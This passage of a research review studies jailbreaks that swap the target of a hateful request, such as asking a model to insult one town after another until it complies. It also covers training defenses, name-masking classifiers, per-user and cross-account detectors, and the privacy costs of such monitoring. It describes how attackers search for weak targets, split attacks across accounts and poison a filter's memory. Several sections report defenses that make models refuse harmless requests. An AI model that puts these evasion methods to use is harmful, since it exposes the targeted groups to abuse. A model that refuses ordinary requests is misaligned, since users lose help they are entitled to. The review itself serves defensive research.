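Some of the figures need caution. For comments and other short texts, Proebsting and colleagues report that the Claude filter wrongly flagged 60% of harmless texts overall and had a ratio of 1.97 for white people. Together, these numbers would mean it flagged 118% of the harmless texts about white people, so at least one must be wrong or measure something else, such as an average over separate datasets. Some flags counted as mistakes may also have been correct. The researchers read 50 short texts that, according to the labels, OpenAI's system had wrongly flagged, and found bias against a named group in 23 of them.

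The audit dates from 2024, but Hartmann and colleagues' newer test of moderation services and two 2026 studies of chatbots, all described earlier, had similar results on harmless text. The 2026 studies tested the chatbots' own refusals, so they don't show whether the moderation systems in the audit have improved.

The audit also shows that testing whether a system allows harmless speech about a group requires ordinary texts as well as templates with the names swapped. On short phrases that differed only in the group's name, OpenAI's system wrongly flagged those about non-Christian groups at a tenth of the overall rate. But across all the short texts, it treated non-Christian groups worst, with a ratio of 2.19. OpenAI had trained the system on similar templates, so it had probably learned to ignore the names in simple phrases without learning to recognize harmless writing about the same people.

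## Can training or filtering make protection equal across targets?

Training can extend protection to a group that the training data never mentions, but no experiment has shown that it makes protection equal across targets. Several training methods make models much harder to jailbreak, but the studies of these methods varied the framing of a harmful request, not its target. Filtering can treat all targets alike by hiding their names, but it then ignores the target even when the target matters.

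### Training on the failures

Suppose a systematic search has shown that a model refuses to insult Town A but insults Town C. The developer can turn this failure into a training example with three parts: the request about Town C, a refusal that the model should prefer, and the insulting verse it actually wrote. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such examples. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀. For a request x, a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, it calculates

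Δ = log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))

and minimizes −log(1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))), where β sets how strongly the loss reacts to Δ. The first term measures how much likelier the preferred reply has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The loss falls as the difference grows.

Brito and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B. The rejected replies were the model's own harmful responses to their jailbreak prompts, and the preferred replies were Gemini's refusals. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, then tested the model on those roughly 2,000 prompts. Its defense rate on them rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a second run, they left out the jailbreak strategy that presents a hateful claim as an exercise in logic, and the defense rate against that strategy rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

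The first result matters because no developer can list every possible target. Brito and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general concept of harm. The model may also have learned to recognize their prompts, because one Qwen model wrote all of them and the prompts about Native Americans used the same four strategies as the training prompts. The second run suggests that familiar strategies aren't the whole explanation, because the gain on the unseen strategy (about 2.3 in log-odds) was larger than the gain on the unseen group (about 1.7).

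The experiment shows that protection improved, but not that it became more equal. Before training, the defense rate for Native Americans was about 4 points below the model's average. Brito and colleagues report no rates for the other groups after training. If those rates had risen to 0.95, the gap would have grown to 22 points.

Brito and colleagues held out only one group, and the training data still covered other ethnic groups, such as Black and Mexican people. The result might not extend to a group whose abuse takes a different form. The model is also very small. The test included no harmless prompts, as they acknowledge, so a model that had started refusing 73% of all prompts would have produced the same result.

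*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) included harmless prompts when it trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the model refused every harmful prompt. It also refused 11% of the harmless ones, fewer than before DPO. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were low-quality. DPO trains a model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful reply, so the loss can fall even if the model gets worse at writing Hausa.

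### Consistency training for outputs

In Brito and colleagues' experiment, the good replies came from another model. Consistency training takes them from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version for outputs has four steps:

1. Collect plain harmful requests and wrap each one in several jailbreaks.
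2. Keep the pairs for which the model refuses the plain request and answers the wrapped one (830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model).
3. Record the model's reply to the plain request.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that same reply to the wrapped request.

A later method changes the last two steps. Training on recorded replies can teach a model to copy their wording, so *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* has the model write a new reply to the wrapped request at every training step. A frozen copy of the model, which would have refused the plain request, receives that request and calculates how probable each word of the new reply is. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the words to which the copy gives a low probability.

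The researchers tested this on three open-weight models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They also trained an attacking model against each defended one. The attacker succeeded on 97% of new harmful requests against models with no extra training, and on about 1% against models trained with the new method.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method. The average defense rate is 87% in the abstract, but the attacker broke 87% of the requests according to the introduction and 5% on average according to the results section. The 5% figure fits the rates for individual models (12% and 4% for the two Qwen models), so the new method is probably only a few percentage points better at stopping attacks. The new method has a clearer advantage in preserving other abilities. On gpt-oss-20b, the older method cut accuracy on three general benchmarks to below 10%, while the new method preserved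 much more of it.

### Consistency training for internal activity

Irpan and colleagues' other version never trains on a reply. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word. Training pulls the numbers for the wrapped prompt toward the ones that the original model produced for the plain prompt, by minimizing the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

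over all layers and over the words that both prompts share at the end. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with DPO for comparison, were:

| | Attacks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | Attacks that succeeded (WildguardTest) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
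| Internal consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Output consistency and DPO stopped most attacks, but the model then refused many more harmless prompts. The prompts were written to look harmful, so ordinary users would see a lower refusal rate. Irpan and colleagues also did not mix in examples of harmless requests with helpful answers, which is the usual remedy. They conclude that internal consistency had almost no effect on refusals of harmless prompts. That holds for the Gemma models, but Gemini answered 7 fewer of the 86 XSTest prompts, a drop small enough to be chance.

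In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more kinds of internal consistency. One matches the features a model computes within each layer, and the other matches its attention, which determines the earlier words it draws on. They also tried consistency training on four other problems and checked whether training on one affected another.

In Gemma 3 27B, output training on jailbreaks also made the model less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer. But training the same model to stay calm when users kept rejecting its work raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

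In their results, jailbreaks still succeeded 51% of the time after output training on jailbreaks, slightly more often than without any training (49%). Irpan and colleagues had cut the rate from 76.4% to 11.0% with the same method, on a model of the same family and size, using prompts from the same collection. The benefit evidently depends on details of the training setup.

### From framings to targets

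All of these experiments trained models to resist changes of framing or context, so we can only infer that the method would work for target swaps. Adapting it looks simple for outputs. The developer takes the model's refusal to insult Town A, changes the name to Town C, and trains the model to give the edited refusal when the request names Town C.

When two requests differ only in the town they name, however, neither serves as the plain request whose answer the developer already trusts. Like the metamorphic relation, a consistency objective doesn't show which answer is right, so the developer has to specify that the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only pairs with a safe reply to the plain request.

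Matching internal activity is less suitable here because the town is part of the request, whereas a model can safely ignore a jailbreak's wrapping. If training makes the internal state for Town C resemble the one for Town A, the model may confuse the two when someone asks about their history. The name also comes last in the insulting-verse template, so the two prompts have almost no shared text after it where internal activity could be matched.

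*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers, most of them at Meta, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, then trained a small Qwen model on the pairs for which it shouldn't. But they measured answer quality, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

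Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. This was partly because the reward model, which scores replies during training, gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Safety training could go wrong in the same way, since a grader that is stricter about insults to Town A than to Town C would teach the model to make the same distinction.

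Demir and colleagues' best method works around the reward model's bias. For a prompt about a man, it collects the model's replies to that prompt and its replies to the matching prompt about a woman, with the gendered words swapped. It scores both sets under the prompt about the man, so any bonus the reward model gives that prompt applies to both, and penalizes the squared difference between their average scores. It then does the same under the prompt about the woman.

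AI judges rated this method best for equal treatment in open-ended answers. A simpler method made the probabilities of each next word similar under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, because the replies began alike and then diverged.

None of the methods fully prevented the increase in bias during reinforcement learning. But Demir and colleagues also mixed in pairs for which the person's group should affect the answer, and equalized only the other pairs. The answers that needed to differ stayed as good. So a developer can equalize only some requests, provided someone has decided which differences should remain.

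### Instructions to be fair

An older approach uses instructions instead of training. Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, placed harmful requests inside a fiction-writing frame in which the requester claimed an identity, such as being wealthy or poor. The identities therefore described the person asking and not the target. Llama 2 complied more often when the requester claimed to belong to a marginalized group. Lee and Seong then added an instruction about fairness to the prompt:

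| Model | Compliance, marginalized | Compliance, privileged | Gap in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8 | 23.7% |
| Llama 2, after | 17.1% | 14.3% | 2.9 | 15.7% |
| Phi, before | 43.9% | 38.3% | 5.6 | 41.1% |
| Phi, after | 42.1% | 40.8% | 1.3 | 41.4% |
| Qwen2, before | 19.7% | 16.7% | 3.0 | 18.2% |
| Qwen2, after | 17.5% | 19.0% | 1.5 (reversed) | 18.3% |

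The last column is the simple average of the two rates. It fell only for Llama 2, so Lee and Seong's claim that a lower average made the system safer holds only for that model. In the other two models, the instruction shifted compliance from one set of requesters to the other and left the average about the same.

They also tried other researchers' instruction-based defenses on Llama 2. With one of these, the gap was 6.3 points rather than 8.8, but the model complied with 56.0% of requests from marginalized requesters and 49.8% of those from privileged ones, far more than with no defense.

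The fairness instruction was attractive mainly because it added only 2.4% to reply time, compared with 44.6% for a separate safety classifier. Lee and Seong measured only attack success, so the instruction's effect on harmless requests is unknown. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested.

### Hiding the name from a classifier

A moderation classifier can't treat two names differently if it never receives them. Software can replace the target's name in each request with a neutral placeholder, so that requests for insulting verse about Town A and Town C both reach the classifier as requests about "the residents of [PLACE]" and get the same score. The chatbot still receives the real name, so it can still refuse one request and fulfill the other.

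Direct tests of this on chatbot safeguards appear to be lacking. It is encouraging that Jin and colleagues' classifiers still detected hate speech about as well after training to rely less on group names. Removing the names entirely is more drastic, and it discards information that a classifier sometimes needs:

- A placeholder can hide whether a user wants to test the security of their own server or a hospital's.
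- Some insults are recognizable only if the reader knows the group. Brito and colleagues mention the watermelon, which features in a racist stereotype in the United States but has no such meaning in Portuguese.
- Replacing a slur with a neutral placeholder removes the plainest evidence of hatred, while leaving it in place reveals the group.

The software that finds names can also miss some targets more often than others, which moves the unequal treatment from the classifier to the name-finding step. If the software recognizes Town A 99% of the time and little-known Town C only 60% of the time, 40% of the requests about Town C reach the classifier with the name still in them.

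A developer could keep some of the lost information by using more specific placeholders, such as [USER'S OWN SYSTEM] and [PRIVATE PERSON]. The developer could also score each request twice, once with the name and once with the placeholder, and act on the higher score. If an insult scores 0.9 with the placeholder and 0.3 with Town C's name, the service would use 0.9. Every town would then get at least the protection that the placeholder gives. But harmless requests would still trigger false alarms when a name alone raises the score.

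In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) offer indirect evidence of how classifiers perform when the target isn't named. They rewrote each of 4,745 hateful posts as a reasonable-sounding argument against the same group. A second version replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and a third also hid the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation. Twelve moderation systems and language models detected an average of 76.8% of the original posts, 43.5% of the arguments that named the group, 32.9% of those with a coded reference, and 21.2% of the third version.

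Part of the drop in detection from 43.5% to 32.9% may be reasonable. Human reviewers found a hostile message in 85% of the arguments that named the group and in 76% of the coded ones. If detection had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 38.9%, so the weaker message could explain a little under half of the drop.

One system, Qwen3Guard, scored higher when the reference was coded, rising from 27.7% to 70.8%, compared with 57.9% on the original, openly hateful posts. The main test contained only hateful text, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Qwen3Guard may just be flagging coded language in general, including harmless uses of it.

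Placeholders might do better than coded references, because they show that the text is about some group, and a developer can train the classifier to expect them. A safeguard could also try to write out what a text implies before judging it. In another experiment, Su and colleagues added the unstated premise of each argument, and Qwen3-4B's detection of the most disguised version rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. A large gain is unsurprising, since the premise makes the hostility explicit.

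### A joint criterion

Low variance is a bad goal by itself. The smaller Qwen-3 model had low variance because it complied with harmful requests almost equally often for every group. A model that refuses everything has no variance, and its worst-slot compliance is zero. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's safety, reports a control experiment in which models trained on refusals satisfied all of the study's safety measures. They may have done so by refusing indiscriminately, and the study doesn't resolve this.

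A better criterion sets three limits at once, for targets with no relevant difference between them:

- the compliance rate for harmful requests stays below a limit even for the worst slot
- the standard deviation of the compliance rate across targets stays below a second limit
- the refusal rate for harmless requests stays below a third limit, even for the target with the most refusals.

With limits of 5%, 2 percentage points and 5%, some invented models with 40 towns would do as follows:

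| Model | Worst-slot compliance | Standard deviation | Highest over-refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with everything | 100% | 0 | 0% | Fails |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 | 100% | Fails |
| Complies 1% of the time for 38 towns, 40% for two | 40% | 8.5 points | 3% | Fails |
| The same model, trained to refuse requests about the two weak towns | 2% | 0.2 points | 30% | Fails |
| The same model, with harmless requests about those towns added to the training | 3% | 0.4 points | 4% | Passes |

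The second limit adds little once the first is strict, because if no town's rate exceeds 5%, the standard deviation can't exceed 2.5 points. The second limit is more useful for jailbreaks, where even the best-protected group may have a high compliance rate, but it still matters how unevenly failures are spread across groups. A large spread among the tested towns also suggests that untested towns could have even higher rates.

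None of the training experiments reports all three figures by target. Brito and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues tested them but didn't separate the results by target.

A developer can also train for the worst slot directly. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (the measure of error), and two weak towns contribute little to an average. In the 40-town model, halving the compliance rate for the two weak towns would lower the average by 1 point, while eliminating compliance for the 38 strong towns would lower it by 0.95. Group distributionally robust optimization instead solves

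min over θ of max over q of (q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_B L_B(θ))

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_b is the loss for group b, and the q's are nonnegative and add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. If the loss is the compliance rate, halving the rate for the weak towns lowers the objective from 40% to 20%, and improving the strong towns doesn't lower it at all.

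*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this objective to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty. For safety, the groups would have to include harmless requests about each town as well as harmful ones, because a model could otherwise minimize the objective by refusing everything.

Checking the first limit takes many requests. To show with 95% confidence that none of the 40 towns has a rate above 5%, a tester who allows no failures needs 131 refusals for each town, or 5,240 in total. A town with a true rate of 1% would fail that test 73% of the time, so a practical test has to allow a few failures and use even more requests. The test should also include towns that the training data never named, because a model could meet all three limits for the towns on the developer's list and still insult other towns.

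## Can a service detect and contain a search across targets?

A service can often detect a search that comes from one account, because the search consists of many requests that differ only in one name. The service can then block the account and use the results of the search to repair its safeguards. Researchers have built such detectors for related attacks, but nobody appears to have tested one on target substitution.

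### What a single-message filter misses

A filter that judges each message separately doesn't use the messages before it. In an earlier example, a classifier scored an insult 0.9 when a placeholder replaced the town but only 0.3 when the text named Town C, so the request about Town C looks fairly harmless on its own. But if the same user has just sent 20 requests that differ only in the town, and all of them scored 0.9, the low score is probably a mistake. The user's history therefore shows both the search and the weak spot, which is the town whose score doesn't match the others.

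*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested a filter with a memory for each user on harmful projects split into innocent-looking questions. The filter scores every prompt, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious ones, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one.) With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Requests for abuse of one town after another are much more blatant than the questions in the study, so a filter of this kind should detect them more easily.

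### A graph of similar requests

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, look at how a user's requests relate to one another. They built their detector, AdvGuard, to stop people from extracting an application's system prompt through repeated questions. It works in five steps:

1. A small model turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
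2. The system finds the most similar earlier request in the session and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which it sets using 10,000 ordinary requests.
3. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked requests.
4. A statistical test picks out groups whose total is unusually high.
5. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups and decides whether they look like an attack. If so, the system blocks the rest of the session.

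A group needs at least 30 requests before the last two steps apply. Until then, the system relies on an ordinary filter for single messages. The results were:

| Test | Attack requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction, mixed with unrelated requests | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
| Prompt extraction, mixed with long conversations | 100% | 1.3–3.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 93.7% | 10.1% |

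The graph may have added little in the jailbreak test, which is closer to target substitution. LLM Guard, a filter that judges single messages, caught exactly the same share of jailbreaks as the graph-based system and flagged 12.7% of the harmless requests. The two systems also had identical detection rates, to two decimals, in a prompt injection test, which is an odd coincidence for such different detectors.

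Even a 3% false alarm rate is high for a large service. In the first test, one request in ten was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were, and a detector caught 95% of attack requests and flagged 3% of harmless ones, only about 3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

The 30-request minimum also limits how much the detector can prevent. In the example with 40 towns, two of them weak, someone who names each town once has a 75% chance of getting at least one verse. If the towns come in random order and the service blocks the account from the thirtieth request on, the chance is still about 62%. The block is more useful after the search, because it stops the person from returning to a weak town. AdvGuard was less reliable when it acted sooner. With a minimum of ten requests, it missed 38% of the attack requests in one test. A detector for target substitution could probably work with fewer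 requests than AdvGuard, since requests built from one template resemble each other more closely and the model refuses most of them.

It would also need to consider what the requests ask for, because the neural network in the last step receives only the similarities and the pattern of links. A travel writer who asks for a short history of each of 40 towns would produce much the same graph as someone who asks for 40 insults. Combining the graph with a harm score for each request would separate these two users.

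### From one failure to every target

When a search gets a reply, the service can also see where its protection failed. It can fix that one case, or treat it as a sample of a larger problem. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the second approach on jailbreaks. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each that kept the strategy but asked for different harmful behaviors. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and ordinary user requests.

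Averaged over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the updated filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of modified versions by 93.6%. Much of this came from the imitations, since attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average against a filter trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when the imitations were included. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, probably in part because the filter had trained on requests from the same collection as the test. The models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly as evidence that a few examples can be enough.

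For target substitution, the service would keep the request and change the target. Suppose it finds that the model insults Town C. One failure doesn't show whether the weakness lies in the name or in the request, so the service should generate the same request about all 40 towns and all 20 of its test requests about Town C, for a total of 59 harmful examples. Adding invented names that aren't on any list would help the filter learn that the name doesn't matter.

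The expanded training can also repair weak towns that nobody has reported yet. If the service repairs only Town C, bringing its rate down to 1%, someone who tries all 40 towns still has a 59% chance of getting a verse, because the other weak town is untouched. If the expanded training brings that town down to 1% as well, the chance falls to 33%, and each verse takes an average of 100 requests. These figures assume that the expansion works as well for targets as it did for harmful behaviors, which Peng and colleagues didn't test.

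Later studies tried the same idea with their own systems instead of repeating the original benchmark. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar jailbreaks and learns from them. The filter needed a median of two updates to block every attack of a new type, half as many as Llama Guard (Meta's filter) needed when trained the same way. Afterwards, its F1 score on familiar material was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard.

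*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating a commercial filter from the security company Sangfor. The system prepares an update for a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. When the threat is a new jailbreak technique, the system writes examples for ten categories of harm and rejects any batch that leaves a category out. A developer could add a list of targets to that check, so that no update covers only the town in the original report.

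Peng and colleagues caution that this approach suits failures that do little harm individually, since the service must detect a failure before it can respond. An insulting verse usually does little enough harm, but if a text helps start a riot, the repair comes too late.

### Remembering what to allow

A filter trained on 59 harmful requests, most of them naming real towns, could start refusing harmless questions about those towns. When Ming and colleagues add a new category of harm, they guard against this by pairing the harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the pairing into a memory that the filter consults, so the filter can learn without retraining.

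Each entry in the memory describes a kind of attack, when to block a request, and when to allow one that looks similar. An entry for the towns might block verses that insult the residents of any real town and allow affectionate verses and questions about local history. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the most similar entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the filter blocks or allows the request based on the rest. Entries are organized by method of attack rather than topic, so a single entry could cover all 40 towns.

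The researchers tested Membrane against six kinds of jailbreak, using harmful requests to a chatbot (HarmBench) and harmful tasks for an AI agent with tools (AgentHarm). The ranges cover the six kinds:

| | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got past the filter | 0–22.3% | 0.9–53.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.9–6.1% | 7.4–14.0% |

Competing defenses refused 28% to 85% of the harmless agent tasks, though several stopped more attacks. Storing both sets of conditions evidently reduced Membrane's refusals of harmless agent tasks, which averaged 6.3% across the test settings with the conditions and 20.5% without them. However, Membrane let somewhat fewer attacks through without the conditions.

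Membrane can also learn while in use, but this tends to increase refusals of harmless requests. One test used a persuasion-based jailbreak method that Membrane's memory didn't cover. As Membrane learned, the success rate of these attacks on the agent fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of the 12 tests of this kind.

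A memory that learns from users can also store false information. When Choi and colleagues planted false entries directly in the memory, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to as much as 32.1%, while jailbreak success barely rose. Giving unvetted entries little weight removed the effect. Vetting matters for target substitution because false entries about one town could make the service refuse ordinary questions about it. Like the other studies, this one reports no results by target.

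### Several accounts, and models outside the service

AdvGuard examines one session at a time and assumes that an attacker doesn't use several accounts. Other systems compare accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from all users and has a language model review a group once it contains enough suspicious ones. The system was designed for cyberattacks divided among accounts. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and flagged 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 75% with a similar false alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, at a false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

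During two months of red-teaming, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Target substitution reuses a template in the same way, so the system may catch it too.

Khilar (2026) is less optimistic in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, which uses only the content of requests to look for groups of accounts that jointly copy a model's abilities. Ordinary users also send similar requests, for example when hundreds of students work on the same homework problems before a deadline. A hostile group can therefore be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. When hostile accounts made up 2.5% or less of those monitored, no detector both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. Reusing the same wording can still expose a group. Khilar cites a campaign,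 reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which Anthropic could link more than 3,500 accounts because they all used the same prompt.

Providers can also link accounts through payment details or identity checks. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that defenses based on history need reliable links of this kind. They also note that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

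None of this protects a model that someone runs on their own computer, because the provider doesn't receive the requests and its filter updates don't reach the copy. The only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights. Most of the models with large gaps between groups in the jailbreak tests were ones that anyone can download.

### Auditors, teachers and privacy

A harm score can distinguish someone collecting insults from a travel writer, but not from an auditor. Khorramrouz and Levy sent tens of thousands of hateful requests that differed only in the group they targeted, which is the pattern a detector should flag. A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda might send a smaller set. Khilar found the same problem with tests of mathematical ability. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of questions, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often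 as it did for real copying.

Detection can also distort an audit without the auditor noticing. Suppose a service starts refusing everything after the thirtieth similar request. An auditor who tests the 40 towns in alphabetical order will see every request about the last ten refused, even if the model would readily insult them in a new conversation. The compliance rate p(t, e) then depends on earlier requests as well as on the template and the target. The auditor needs one test with the history check off, to measure the model, and another with it on, to measure what a persistent user would get.

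A provider could register auditors and exempt them, much as Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for approved security professionals. But the provider would then decide who may examine it, and could turn away its critics. Exempt accounts might also get different answers than ordinary users get. For unregistered users, a temporary pause and a review by a person would do less damage than an automatic ban. Khilar also recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm.

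Human review means that employees read private conversations. The history is also sensitive, most of all in countries that punish criticism of the government, because a record of the groups, politicians and religions someone has asked about reveals a lot about them. Monitoring across accounts extends these privacy risks to everyone, since the system has to compare the requests of people who have done nothing suspicious. Khilar warns that pooling all users' requests can also create new ways for information to leak.

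A service can reduce the privacy risk by keeping less data. AdvGuard retains only the 20 most suspicious groups of requests in a session and clears its graph at regular intervals, such as every 24 hours. Keeping less data also leaves less evidence of a search, so each provider has to decide how much private information to keep. To detect a search for insulting verses, keeping a day of one account's requests seems easier to justify than keeping a permanent record of everyone's.
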